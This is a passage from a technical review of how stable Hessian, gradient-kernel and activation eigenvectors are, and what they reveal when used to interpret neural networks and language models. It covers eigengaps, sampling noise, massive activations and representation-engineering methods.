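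The class gradients also suggest why the subspace moves slowly. Liao and Kyrillidis study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The parameters move along −g, so the vector g_c − g changes at the rate −(H_c − H)g, where H_c is the Hessian for class c alone. Only the part of this change that points out of the span can turn the subspace, and this part is small because H and H_c are large mainly along directions already inside the span. Liao and Kyrillidis prove that the subspace turns no faster than a constant times the size of this part divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of centred class gradients. In both stable networks, they found that this part was much smaller than that singular value.

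The proof concerns the span of the class gradients, not the Hessian's eigenvectors. Liao and Kyrillidis give a partial argument for why the two subspaces match, but they list a full theoretical justification and the failure in the third network as open problems.

### A narrowing gap at the edge of stability

Eigenvalues within the top subspace can approach each other during training. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks using full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set.

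Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Networks often train with their top eigenvalue staying near this limit, a state known as the edge of stability. Here η was 0.01, so the limit was 200. When the network reached it, the top three eigenvalues were 200.3, 99.7 and 46.0.

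The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first was about 0.50 and later rose as high as 0.93. Even when the ratio was 0.90, 95 per cent of the gradient's squared length lay along the first eigenvector and only 3.6 per cent along the second.

The stability limit can explain this. When λ₁ is at the limit, each step multiplies an oscillation along the first eigenvector by −1, so the oscillation persists. If another eigenvalue is 10 per cent lower, the multiplier along its eigenvector is −0.8, and an oscillation there shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten steps. So two eigenvalues can be close and still affect training very differently.

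An eigenvector can also stay well determined as the gap narrows. With a top eigenvalue near 200, a ratio of 0.93 between the second and first eigenvalues leaves a gap of about 14. Kwag and colleagues used the full training set and accepted an eigenvector only if its normalised numerical error was below 10⁻⁴, so the two directions were well separated for that data set. As a precaution, they excluded checkpoints with a relative gap below 5 per cent from one analysis, and the result barely changed. A different sample of images could still shift the matrix by more than the gap.

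The first eigenvector can rotate even when the gradient is concentrated. Kwag and colleagues tracked how closely it aligned with the gradients of different groups of images. At the onset of the edge of stability, it was almost parallel to the gradient of images that they had artificially pushed far from their class average. It then rotated towards the gradient of images near the boundary between the classes. When they halved the learning rate at the onset, the limit rose to 400, and the eigenvector did not rotate until the network reached that new limit. The rotation was therefore an effect of training rather than noise, and a description of the eigenvector at the onset would have been out of date later in the same run.

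### Is the stable subspace where learning happens?

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the top subspace. Because a small step reduces the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, a step that keeps only the part of the gradient inside the top subspace should reduce the loss almost as much as a full step. They concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

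Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether networks learn through the part of each update that lies in the top subspace, the span of the top Hessian eigenvectors. They trained networks on small subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SST2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, until more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length lay in that subspace. From then on they projected every update onto it, recomputing the subspace at each step. The loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they instead removed the top-subspace part of every update, training went as well as before, although this discarded most of each update. The networks still had more to learn at the switch, when the CIFAR-10 network was only about 53 per cent accurate.

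The cause was minibatch noise. When Song and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full training set, the gradient left the top subspace almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. They reproduced the effect with a loss that has just two parameters:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The top eigenvector points along x, where the valley is steep. Each noisy step adds or subtracts 100y in the x-part of the gradient. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a step multiplies x by 0.9 and randomly adds or subtracts 0.01y, which keeps x at a typical size of about 0.023y. The x-part of the gradient is then about 23y and the y-part is y, so the gradient's component along the top eigenvector is 99.9 per cent of its length. But the steps along x only undo the latest noise, and all the lasting progress is along y.

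This also shows that the 2018 argument went wrong by ignoring the second-order effect of noise, which is largest where the curvature is largest and can cancel the expected gain there. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) supports this explanation by proving that, if the curvatures differ enough, there is a range of step sizes for which updates projected onto the top subspace raise the loss and updates projected onto the bulk lower it.

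Training can work in a small subspace, but not in the one spanned by the top Hessian eigenvectors. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how a network's final parameters depend on its initial ones. Restricting training to about 750 of the directions most sensitive to the starting point, or to about 1,000 of the least sensitive, did little harm to the final test loss. Training made no progress in the paper's "bulk" subspace, which comes from the training Jacobian and differs from the Hessian's bulk.

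The top Hessian directions can nevertheless affect what a network learns. In Kwag and colleagues' experiment, staying at the edge of stability sped up learning on atypical and mislabelled images and slowed it on typical ones. Vigna and Bontemps moved a trained network 20 steps through the bulk and found that accuracy on every class stayed within 0.2 percentage points. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result, because most bulk directions are nearly flat, whereas training follows the bulk direction in which the loss falls.

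The top few eigenvectors of one checkpoint are therefore not enough to show what a network has learned. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* addresses this by removing the directions it has already collected before computing the next checkpoint's eigenvectors, so its basis gradually adds slower, more lasting directions.

### Measurements on language models

A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the rule of C − 1 outliers is little help in deciding where to cut its spectrum. Granziol and Juarev have computed Hessian spectra for models with up to 100 billion parameters, but we can't tell from a spectrum alone whether the eigenvectors are stable.

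In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the edge of stability in language models with up to 787 million parameters, using a definition adapted to minibatch training. It was common but not universal, and it disappeared when the learning rate was small enough or the batch size fell below a critical threshold. The Hessian also kept some negative eigenvalues during training, smaller in magnitude than the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues measured curvature and the stability of training steps, but they did not measure whether the eigenvectors kept their directions. The top eigenvector may rotate at the edge of stability in language models, as it did in Kwag and colleagues' image network.

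The link between gradients and the Hessian also seems to extend to language models, at least for single weight matrices. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) reports that, in a toy model, a slightly larger subspace computed from the gradient covered most of the Hessian's top four directions. Some of these comparisons used only 16 dimensions, where a random five-dimensional subspace would cover 31 per cent of those directions on average. Results for single matrices may also not carry over to the full Hessian, because Granziol and Juarev found that treating the Hessian as a set of separate blocks can produce errors as large as the Hessian.

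Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, studied the gradient matrices of language models rather than their Hessians, but included a control that Hessian studies could also use. Some memory-saving optimisers restrict each update to the top 128 singular directions of the gradient and recompute these directions at regular intervals. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the subspace appeared to move by 74 per cent of the maximum possible distance between recomputations. When Thomas split a single batch in two and computed the subspace from each half at the same training step, the two subspaces still differed by 73 per cent of the maximum.

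Two random subspaces of this size would be separated by about 80 per cent of the maximum distance, so the halves agreed only modestly better than chance. About 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. Near the cut at 128, neighbouring singular values differed by only about half a per cent. Averaging over more data did not open a gap, because the tail of the spectrum shrank more slowly than pure noise would. Thomas found the same pattern in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

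To tell whether a language model's Hessian subspace moves during training, a study would need to compare it across checkpoints, because a moving subspace can look stable over small steps. The study would also need to compare subspaces computed from separate batches at the same checkpoint, because sampling noise can make a stable subspace appear to move.

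## What do the eigenvectors of gradient kernels reveal, and how stable are they?

An eigenvector of the Hessian is hard to interpret because it lists millions of parameter changes. An eigenvector of the gradient kernel assigns one number to each input, so an analyst can look at the inputs with the highest and lowest numbers and ask what they have in common. The two kinds of eigenvector are closely related.

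### Patterns over inputs, directions in parameter space

Take a network with one output, and let row i of the matrix J be the gradient of that output on input i with respect to the parameters. With n inputs, the gradient kernel K = JJᵀ is an n-by-n matrix. If u is a unit eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ above zero, then

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = Jᵀ(JJᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu)

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ, a matrix as large as the Hessian, with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √λ, and dividing by that gives a unit vector v. A small step of size ε along v changes the outputs by εJv = ε√λ u. Each pattern u over the inputs is therefore the change in outputs that one parameter direction v produces. Since the two matrices share their nonzero eigenvalues, a near-degenerate cluster in one is also a near-degenerate cluster in the other.

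If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is

H = (1/n)JᵀJ + (1/n) × the sum over i of r_i∇²f(x_i)

where r_i is the output f(x_i) minus its target. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part, and the second shrinks as the errors do. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, accordingly treat the largest eigenvalues of H and K as nearly equivalent, up to a constant.

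### Large eigenvalues first

Gradient descent with very small steps moves the parameters along −Jᵀ(f − y), where f and y list the outputs and targets. Multiplying by J gives the resulting change in the outputs, so apart from a constant factor

d(f − y)/dt = −K(f − y)

If the kernel K stays fixed, the error along each eigenvector shrinks independently by a factor of e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is training time. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the error along the first eigenvector falls to about a thousandth of its initial size by the time the error along the second has halved. The network learns patterns with equal eigenvalues equally fast, so learning speed can't single out axes in the subspace they span either.

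The kernel K stays nearly fixed in very wide networks whose parameters barely move, a regime known as lazy training. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that this fixed kernel depends only on the architecture and the inputs, not on the labels. Relabelling every image would leave the kernel's eigenvectors unchanged, so their stability is not evidence that the network has learned anything. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) contrasts lazy training with feature learning, where the kernel changes as fast as the loss. Interpreters are interested in feature learning, so the eigenvectors they study move during training.

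### How the eigenvectors move

If the kernel changes at the rate K̇, the first-order formula from earlier gives the rate at which u_j gains a component along u_k. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, uses it to follow c_j = u_j·f, the part of the output along u_j:

dc_j/dt = −ηλ_j(c_j − u_j·y) + the sum over k ≠ j of c_k(u_k·K̇u_j)/(λ_j − λ_k)

where η is the learning rate. Xu interprets the sum as signal passing from one pattern to another. It grows without limit as two eigenvalues meet, and Xu identifies this with sudden transitions in learning. But the sum comes entirely from the turning of the axes. The outputs themselves change at the rate −ηK(f − y), which has no such denominator and stays finite at a tie. A burst of "transfer" between two nearly tied patterns can therefore occur while the network's behaviour changes smoothly.

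Measurements confirm that the eigenvectors turn towards the labels. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) tracked the top 50 kernel eigenvectors of a small image network over 10,000 training images, and their span rotated during training to contain more of the label vector y. Jiang and colleagues trained networks from the same starting values to roughly the same loss and measured the share of y along each eigenvector u_k, (y·u_k)²/‖y‖². With larger learning rates, the leading eigenvectors contained more of y. Changing the learning rate alone can therefore change the eigenvectors an analyst would interpret.

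The rotation also came in bursts. Jiang and colleagues measured the alignment between the whole kernel and the labels in a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 images. The alignment rose by 0.029 in six steps while the top Hessian eigenvalue was falling, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps while that eigenvalue was rising.

These measurements track only the label vector. A 50-dimensional subspace could keep the same share of that vector while its other directions rotated completely. We also learn little from an eigenvector close to the label vector, because it separates the classes the network was trained to separate.

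### Whole eigenspaces in toy networks

Lin looked for features other than the labels. The simplest test used a network with one hidden layer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that such a network computes with waves in a and waves in b, then with waves in a + b and a − b. Each of these four families has 28 dimensions, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies. The trained network's kernel had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, with sharp drops, or cliffs, at their edges. The eigenvectors in the first block spanned nearly all the waves in a and b, and those in the second spanned nearly all the waves in a + b and a − b.

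Lin matched whole blocks of eigenvectors; matching single eigenvectors would not have worked because of symmetry. One factor in the kernel counts how many numbers two inputs share: 2 for identical pairs, 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. In a simplified kernel with only this factor, all 56 waves in a or b have an eigenvalue of exactly 29, so a mixture of a slow wave in a and a fast wave in b is as valid an eigenvector as either wave. The subspace spanned by the whole block is still well determined because the eigenvalues drop sharply after it.

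This factor does not depend on the weights, and Lin found that the first block already matched the waves in a and b before training. Its near-perfect score is therefore evidence about the inputs and the architecture, not about learning. The second block scored slightly lower on the a + b waves, at 26.53 out of 28, but it is better evidence of learning. Its match was poor before training and improved fastest at the start of grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Both blocks matched their waves far better than random vectors did, so only the comparison with the untrained network distinguishes them.

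Lin computed a separate kernel for each group of weights in the small transformer described earlier, because the largest would have dominated a joint kernel. The transformer's frequencies depend on the random seed. The main run used two frequencies, and the top five eigenvectors of each kernel captured at least 96 per cent of a four-dimensional wave family. Lin attributes the fifth dimension to a constant pattern. Four more seeds gave less uniform results. The last two columns of the table below show how much of the a + b family two blocks of eigenvectors captured.

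| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Final weight matrix, first block | Hidden layer's output matrix, second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.9% | 80% | 54% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 55% | 43% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 68% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 71% | 38% |

In the main run, both figures were about 99 per cent. Lin describes the pattern as robust across runs, which is accurate for the first blocks but overstated for the second. Training stopped after a fixed time, so the run with 67 per cent accuracy may have ended before the network finished learning. The second block also begins where the first ends, so eigenvectors that mix across that boundary affect both.

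Some of these matches can be found without gradients. By Lin's formulas, the kernel for the final weight matrix consists of the inner products between the network's last activation vectors. Principal component analysis of those activations, without subtracting the mean, would give the same patterns over inputs.

### Single eigenvectors in a language model

Lin interpreted individual eigenvectors in the language model Gemma-3-270M, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. The next word belonged to each of eight parts of speech in 128 passages. Lin took the top 25 eigenvectors from a kernel at each of 18 layers, 450 in all. For each of 14 grammatical labels, Lin picked the eigenvector that best separated passages with and without the label in one half of the data, then scored it on the other half, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The selected eigenvector scored 0.994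 for nouns and 0.758 for determiners such as "the". Principal components of activations, chosen in the same way, did worse on 13 of the 14 labels, usually by a few hundredths. In three further draws of passages, the kernel eigenvectors did better in 36 of 41 comparisons.

The scores were repeatable, but the eigenvectors may not have been. In the four draws, the best eigenvector for nouns came from layers 15, 16, 16 and 12, and the best for verbs came from layers 15, 12, 16 and 14. Searching through 450 candidates again in each draw could produce similar scores even if every eigenvector had changed.

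Eigenvectors from different draws can't be compared entry by entry, because their entries refer to different passages. But Lin gives a formula that extends an eigenvector u to any new input x:

F(x) = the sum over i of u_iK(x_i, x)

To test the eigenvectors themselves, an analyst could score a third set of passages with the eigenvectors from two draws and compare the scores, or compare the subspaces that the two sets of eigenvectors span. Lin also found the top 25 eigenvectors with only 50 steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which may not be enough to separate close eigenvalues.

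### Which inputs, and which output?

The modular-addition networks have only 841 possible inputs, and Lin's kernels covered all of them, so there was no sampling error. For a language model, any set of passages is a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and both its size and its composition can affect the eigenvectors. Lin's balanced sample gives conjunctions as much weight as nouns. Ordinary text would weight them differently, so it could produce different eigenvectors however many passages the analyst collected.

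Most networks also have several outputs, each with its own gradients. An analyst can compute one kernel per output or stack all the gradients into a single larger kernel. Shan and Bordelon (2021) found in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* that each output's kernel tends to align with that output's target. In an animal classifier, the leading eigenvector for the "cat" output could therefore differ from the one for "dog" even if both are stable.

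Gemma has 262,144 outputs, one for each possible token. Lin used an equivalent of the stacked kernel in which each eigenvector has 640 numbers per passage. Lin then applied a second decomposition and kept only the top singular vector, which reduced the 640 numbers to one per passage. This step also needs a clear gap between singular values, or that one number could be an arbitrary mixture.

### Eigenvectors of the training path

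The same duality applies to the steps of training. Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* stacks W consecutive parameter updates as the rows of a matrix X and finds the eigenvectors of G = XXᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between updates. In plain gradient descent, each inner product is a gradient kernel between two moments in training, weighted by the network's errors at both. With W = 10, G has ten eigenvalues, σ₁² to σ₁₀², and each eigenvector u gives a direction Xᵀu in parameter space.

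In two language models, Xu found that even σ₁₀ was at least eight times the level below which evenly spread noise would hide it. Xu therefore treats all ten directions as signal and looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring σ values. The Davis–Kahan theorem supports this approach, because a gap makes the subspace above it more stable whether noise or weaker signal lies below.

But Xu applies the theorem to the wrong matrix. The paper bounds the rotation of the parameter-space directions by the change in G divided by the gap, whereas the eigenvectors of G are patterns over the W updates. Suppose W = 2 and each update has length 1 and is rotated 30 degrees from the previous one, always the same way in one plane. G is then identical in every window, so the bound is zero, yet the leading direction turns by 30 degrees each time the window moves by one update. A valid bound would use the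 change in XᵀX, which changes as the direction turns.

Xu's stability score has the same problem. It is one minus the squared ratio of the change in G to the gap. For GPT-2, a small language model, the score averaged 0.82 for the first direction, 0.23 for the two beside the largest gap, and about zero for the rest. Xu counts this ordering as a confirmed prediction, but the formula automatically gives higher scores to directions with larger gaps, so the result describes the eigenvalues and doesn't measure any rotation.

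In another experiment, Xu measured rotation by comparing directions from the two halves of each window, then tested whether weighting directions by their stability improved predictions of how much each one affected the loss. With ten updates per window, weighting lowered the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.76 to 0.21. Xu attributes this to noise, because each half had too few updates to determine more than the first direction. Weighting helped only from 30 updates onwards, where it raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.75. Updates were taken between saved checkpoints, so 30 of them covered 6,000 training steps. A window long enough to determine the directions well may therefore average over real changes in them.

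### Do closing gaps predict transitions?

In Xu's experiments on grokking in small transformers, the gap σ₂² − σ₃² fell sharply before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, and in only one of 24 runs without it. Weight decay could cause both the fall and the grokking, so this comparison can't show that one leads to the other. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) provides a better control with two tasks on which the networks never grokked. With the same weight decay, the gap fell in one of six runs on these tasks, compared with all 12 runs on tasks where the networks did grok.

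The gap is also an absolute difference, so it depends on the size of the updates. In the modular arithmetic runs, it fell about 40-fold on average. Making every update 6.3 times smaller would reduce the gap 40-fold without changing any direction or making any two harder to tell apart. Dividing the gap by the sum of the eigenvalues would remove this effect. For one of the tasks, checkpoints before grokking were so sparse that Xu used windows of only three updates.

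The evidence from language models is weaker. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, reports a correlation of 0.87 between the ratio σ₃/σ₄ and GPT-2's loss on held-out text. Xu chose this ratio because it had the strongest correlation. The largest ratio in each window, which Xu defines as the gap, had a correlation of only 0.66. Changes in the loss came before changes in the best-correlated ratio when windows were ten updates long, but after them when windows were 30 updates long. Because the order depends on window length, it is poor evidence that the ratio gives early warning, and Xu accepts that at this scale the method has no practical advantage over tracking the loss. The odd and even updates placed the gap at the same position in 42 of 50 windows, but this does not show whether they gave the same directions.

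Xu also nudged a trained network along each leading direction and recorded which inputs were most affected. For addition modulo 97, the effects of the top three directions all peaked at nearly the same frequency, which accounted for up to 40 per cent of the power, against a baseline of 2 per cent. One direction below the gap also peaked there, though more weakly. Multiplication showed a similar peak only after Xu reordered the inputs by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than those below the gap. Xu tried five sets of waves for x² + y², and none worked. In arithmetic, researchers can use the algebra of the task to choose which waves to try, but Xu notes that there is no such guide for language, and leaves open whether the leading directions of a language model's updates have any interpretable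 meaning.

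## When is a principal component of a model's activations reliable?

Principal components of activations are easier to compute than eigenvectors of a gradient kernel, because an analyst only has to run the network and record its activations. A language model produces one activation vector per token at every layer, so a large sample is easy to collect, although tokens from the same document are far from independent. But the analyst also chooses which tokens to record and how to process their vectors. Different choices can produce completely different top components, each of which may be perfectly reproducible.

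### From prompts to a named direction

Principal components depend first on the choice of prompts, because a covariance matrix describes only the variation present in the data. If the prompts mix English and computer code, a leading component will probably separate the two, which no component can do if the prompts are all in English. In the role-playing study described earlier, Lu and colleagues worked with a language model to draw up the list of 275 characters. They put 240 questions to each character under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A list with more ghosts and fewer consultants would have changed the variances and possibly the components.

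The analyst then chooses which token positions to use. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over every token of a response. In image networks, the analyst chooses locations in the image instead. Dey and colleagues took one random location from each of a million images, because always using the centre would have over-represented whatever photographers usually put there.

The layer matters too. *Convergence of Spectral Principal Paths* (Tian, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Idefics2-8B, a model that handles both images and text, the cosine between a concept's directions in neighbouring layers rose with depth to about 0.95. Some agreement is expected, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and so leaves much of it unchanged. A cosine of 0.95 still means an angle of about 18 degrees, and differences of this size can add up over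 several layers, as they can over training checkpoints.

Next, the analyst usually subtracts the mean, sometimes rescales the vectors, and computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Finally, the analyst looks at the inputs with the highest and lowest scores on a component and describes what they have in common. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, noise can change which inputs have the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a bard scores 4 on the first component and 0 on the second, and a ghost scores 3 on both. The bard then ranks above the ghost on the first component. If a new sample turns the two axes by 45 degrees, the ghost scores 4.2 on the new first component and the bard only 2.8, so the analyst may describe the component differently.

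### A few enormous activations

Researchers call the enormous activation values mentioned earlier massive activations. They occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Previous research linked them to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their content. A few tokens with massive activations can determine the first component, as the single outlier did in the earlier example.

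Suppose a fraction p of tokens have activation vectors close to au, where u is a unit vector and a is large. The other tokens vary around zero with a total variance of about 1. The massive tokens contribute

p(1 − p)a² uuᵀ

to the covariance matrix. If one token in a hundred is massive and a is 50, this term has an eigenvalue of 24.75, which is 96 per cent of the total variance. Subtracting the mean makes almost no difference, since without centring the eigenvalue would be pa², or 25. No other eigenvalue can be much above 1, so the eigengap is very large and nearly every sample of reasonable size gives the same direction.

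Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first component held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They also recomputed this component without certain tokens. The table gives the component's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers that software adds to a text, for example to show where it starts.

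| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without the first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token works for GPT-2 but not for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Llama, it works only if the software has added a start marker, a setting that an analyst might never check. Removing unusually long vectors works more generally. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, 0.8 per cent of the vectors were more than five times the median length, and removing them reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. The cut-off still needs checking at each layer. In a later layer of the same model, a cut-off of 20 times the median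 removed no vectors and left the first component with 75 per cent of the variance.

In Pythia-1.4B, the size of a token's score on the first component had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of its activation vector. A description based on the highest-scoring tokens would therefore describe the longest vectors. The component also had a cosine of 0.949 with the mean activation, although Delisle and Tan had subtracted the mean. The calculation above predicts this, because massive tokens also shift the mean towards u.

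The effect depends on training and on the layer. In Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in the initial embeddings, 59 per cent after layer 2, 93 per cent after layer 3 and 45 per cent after layer 10. Normalising the final activations reduced its share to 6 per cent. In three untrained copies of the network, the share was about 4 to 5 per cent throughout.

A dominant first component also distorts the variance figures for the other components. After layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the second component accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the total variance but 11 per cent of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan show a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few learned features. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third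 of the variance outside the first component.

### What centring and whitening change

If the activations are not centred, their mean can also produce a large and reproducible first eigenvalue, because the second moment includes the mean as well as the covariance. Suppose all the activation vectors share an offset of length 3 and vary around it with a total variance of 1. The eigenvalues then sum to 10, the largest is at least 9, and its eigenvector lies close to the offset. Almost any sample will give the same result because every vector contains the offset.

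Centring makes it easy to tell whether a dominant first component comes from a shared offset or from massive activations, because it removes the offset completely but leaves massive activations almost unchanged. If the component still dominates after centring, the analyst can recompute it without the longest vectors. Once the dominant component is gone, the new first component may hold only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance, so the analyst needs to check its eigengap against the sampling error.

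Whitening rescales the data so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity. Feucht (2026) explains in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* that there are several ways to do this. If the covariance is AAᵀ, multiplying the centred data by the inverse of A whitens them, but so does multiplying by the inverse of AR for any rotation R. The new coordinates therefore depend on which matrix the software uses.

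Computing principal components of data whitened with its own covariance matrix is pointless, because every eigenvalue is 1 and any set of perpendicular axes is as good as any other. An analyst can instead whiten with the covariance of activations on ordinary text, then decompose a separate set of vectors, such as the average activations for different characters. The top component is the direction in which the characters vary most relative to ordinary text. But whitening magnifies directions that vary little in ordinary text, so errors in the covariance matrix's smallest eigenvalues can have large effects.

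Software often adds a small constant to every eigenvalue to limit this magnification. Delisle and Tan used one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this constant is far larger than a typical eigenvalue, because the other directions average less than a millionth of the total variance each. Whitening then shrinks the first component but barely changes the relative variances of most of the others. A paper that uses whitening should therefore report the constant and the data used to compute the covariance matrix.

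### Reading vectors and differences of means

The influential paper *Representation Engineering* (2023) used principal components to find directions for particular concepts. The method starts with pairs of texts that differ in the concept. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) gives a typical template, which asks the model to consider how much of the concept a text contains. The analyst subtracts one activation vector in each pair from the other. The first principal component of these differences is called the reading vector, and its inner product with a new activation vector gives a score for the concept. The 2023 paper found that this could work better when the two texts in a pair were similar in everything except the concept.

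A simpler method is to subtract the mean activation of one class from that of the other. Let d_i be the difference for pair i, always taken in the same order, and let S be the covariance of these differences. Their mean, m, is the difference of class means. Standard PCA software, applied to these differences, first subtracts m and then returns the top eigenvector of S, which describes how the pairs differ from one another and may be unrelated to the concept.

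*Representation Engineering* avoids this problem for what it calls functions by reversing the sign of every second difference. The mean of the resulting vectors is close to zero, so centring has little effect, and their covariance is approximately

mmᵀ + S

If S is equal in every direction, the top eigenvector lies along m, so PCA gives the same direction as the difference of means. The same holds if m is an eigenvector of S and ‖m‖² is large enough to make its eigenvalue the largest. If another source of variance is larger, the top eigenvector reflects that source instead.

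For example, suppose the two class means are 2 apart and, within each class, activations have a variance of 0.5 along the line between the means and 5 along a perpendicular direction that tracks the topic of the text. If the texts in each pair share a topic, most of the topic variance cancels, leaving, say, 0.5.

| Vectors given to PCA | Variance along m | Variance along the topic | First component |
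|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, same topic in each pair | 5 | 0.5 | concept |
| Differences, unrelated topics | 5 | 10 | topic |
| All activations, without pairing | 1.5 | 5 | topic |

The difference of means is m in all three cases, apart from sampling error. With n independent pairs, the expected squared error is the total variance of the differences divided by n, which does not involve an eigengap. The first principal component becomes an arbitrary mixture of m and the topic direction if the variances along them are nearly equal. The difference of means also has a definite sign, which a principal component lacks.

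Neither method can separate the concept from anything else that changes with it in every pair. If all the honest texts are longer than the dishonest ones, m includes the effect of length, and so does a reading vector that agrees with m. Agreement between the two methods is evidence that one contrast dominates the pairs, but the analyst still has to find out what that contrast is.

One average can also combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) extracted several basis vectors from each data set, and these scored higher than the difference of means at picking out concepts in every model and layer tested. A second random seed produced the same families of concepts, such as hacking, explosives and misinformation in a data set about harmful requests, but the number of vectors changed, and so did how finely they divided each family. The families therefore seem more reliable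 than the boundaries between individual vectors.

### Leading components in AlexNet

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the network's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80 per cent of the variance, while 2,782 single neurons were needed to explain as much. The components were certain to do at least as well as the neurons, because no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can explain more variance than the top 42 components. The size of the difference shows how widely the network spreads its activity over neurons.

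The study also tested whether people could make sense of the components. For each component or neuron, twenty-two participants saw two rows of images, one ordered along its direction and one shuffled, and had to pick the row that changed coherently. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons. But an arbitrary mixture of two components might also produce a coherent row, so success at this task does not show that the eigenvalues were well separated. The results summary gives standard errors for the participants' accuracy but not for the directions.

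Sampling error probably doesn't explain every failure. The 2020 version compared the components of the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image network, with visual properties that researchers had already identified there. Sixteen principal components did not capture the contrast between green and red in either layer, but independent component analysis did. With a million samples, noise is unlikely to be the explanation. A more likely cause is the requirement that components be perpendicular, which was also a suspected cause in the test with artificial filters.

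### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues computed their components from far fewer vectors, between 377 and 463 depending on the model. Each vector was an average over at least ten responses, so its noise was probably modest. The choice of characters is a bigger concern, because a different set might have produced different components.

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
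|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

There are more vectors than characters because a character could supply two. One averaged the responses in which the model fully played the role, and the other averaged those in which it still identified itself as an AI. At least 102 of the 275 characters must have supplied both in Llama, and at least 188 in Qwen. The contrast between role-playing and behaving like an Assistant was therefore partly built into the data, which may have increased the variance of the first component. Repeating the analysis with only the full role-playing vectors would show how much the other vectors affected that component.

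The role-playing result does not seem to depend entirely on one list of prompts. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits instead of characters, building each vector by subtracting responses that suppressed a trait from responses that expressed it. The first component again had traits expected of an Assistant, such as "calm" and "methodical", at one end. Its scores correlated above 0.81 between every pair of models.

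The later role components are less certain. In Llama, the first 19 components explain less than 4 per cent of the variance each on average, so many neighbouring eigenvalues are probably close together. The correlation between Qwen's and Llama's third components was only 0.56. This could reflect a real difference between the models, or the second and third components could have mixed differently in each model while still spanning similar planes. Comparing those planes would distinguish the two explanations.

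The team also compared Gemma's base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, with its instruction-tuned version on the same text. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models, whereas the two models' vectors for any one character had a cosine above 0.99. The higher figure is probably due to a large offset that all the character vectors share, which is removed when the mean is subtracted to compute the components. Cosines between uncentred activations can therefore overstate how closely two models agree on the differences between characters.

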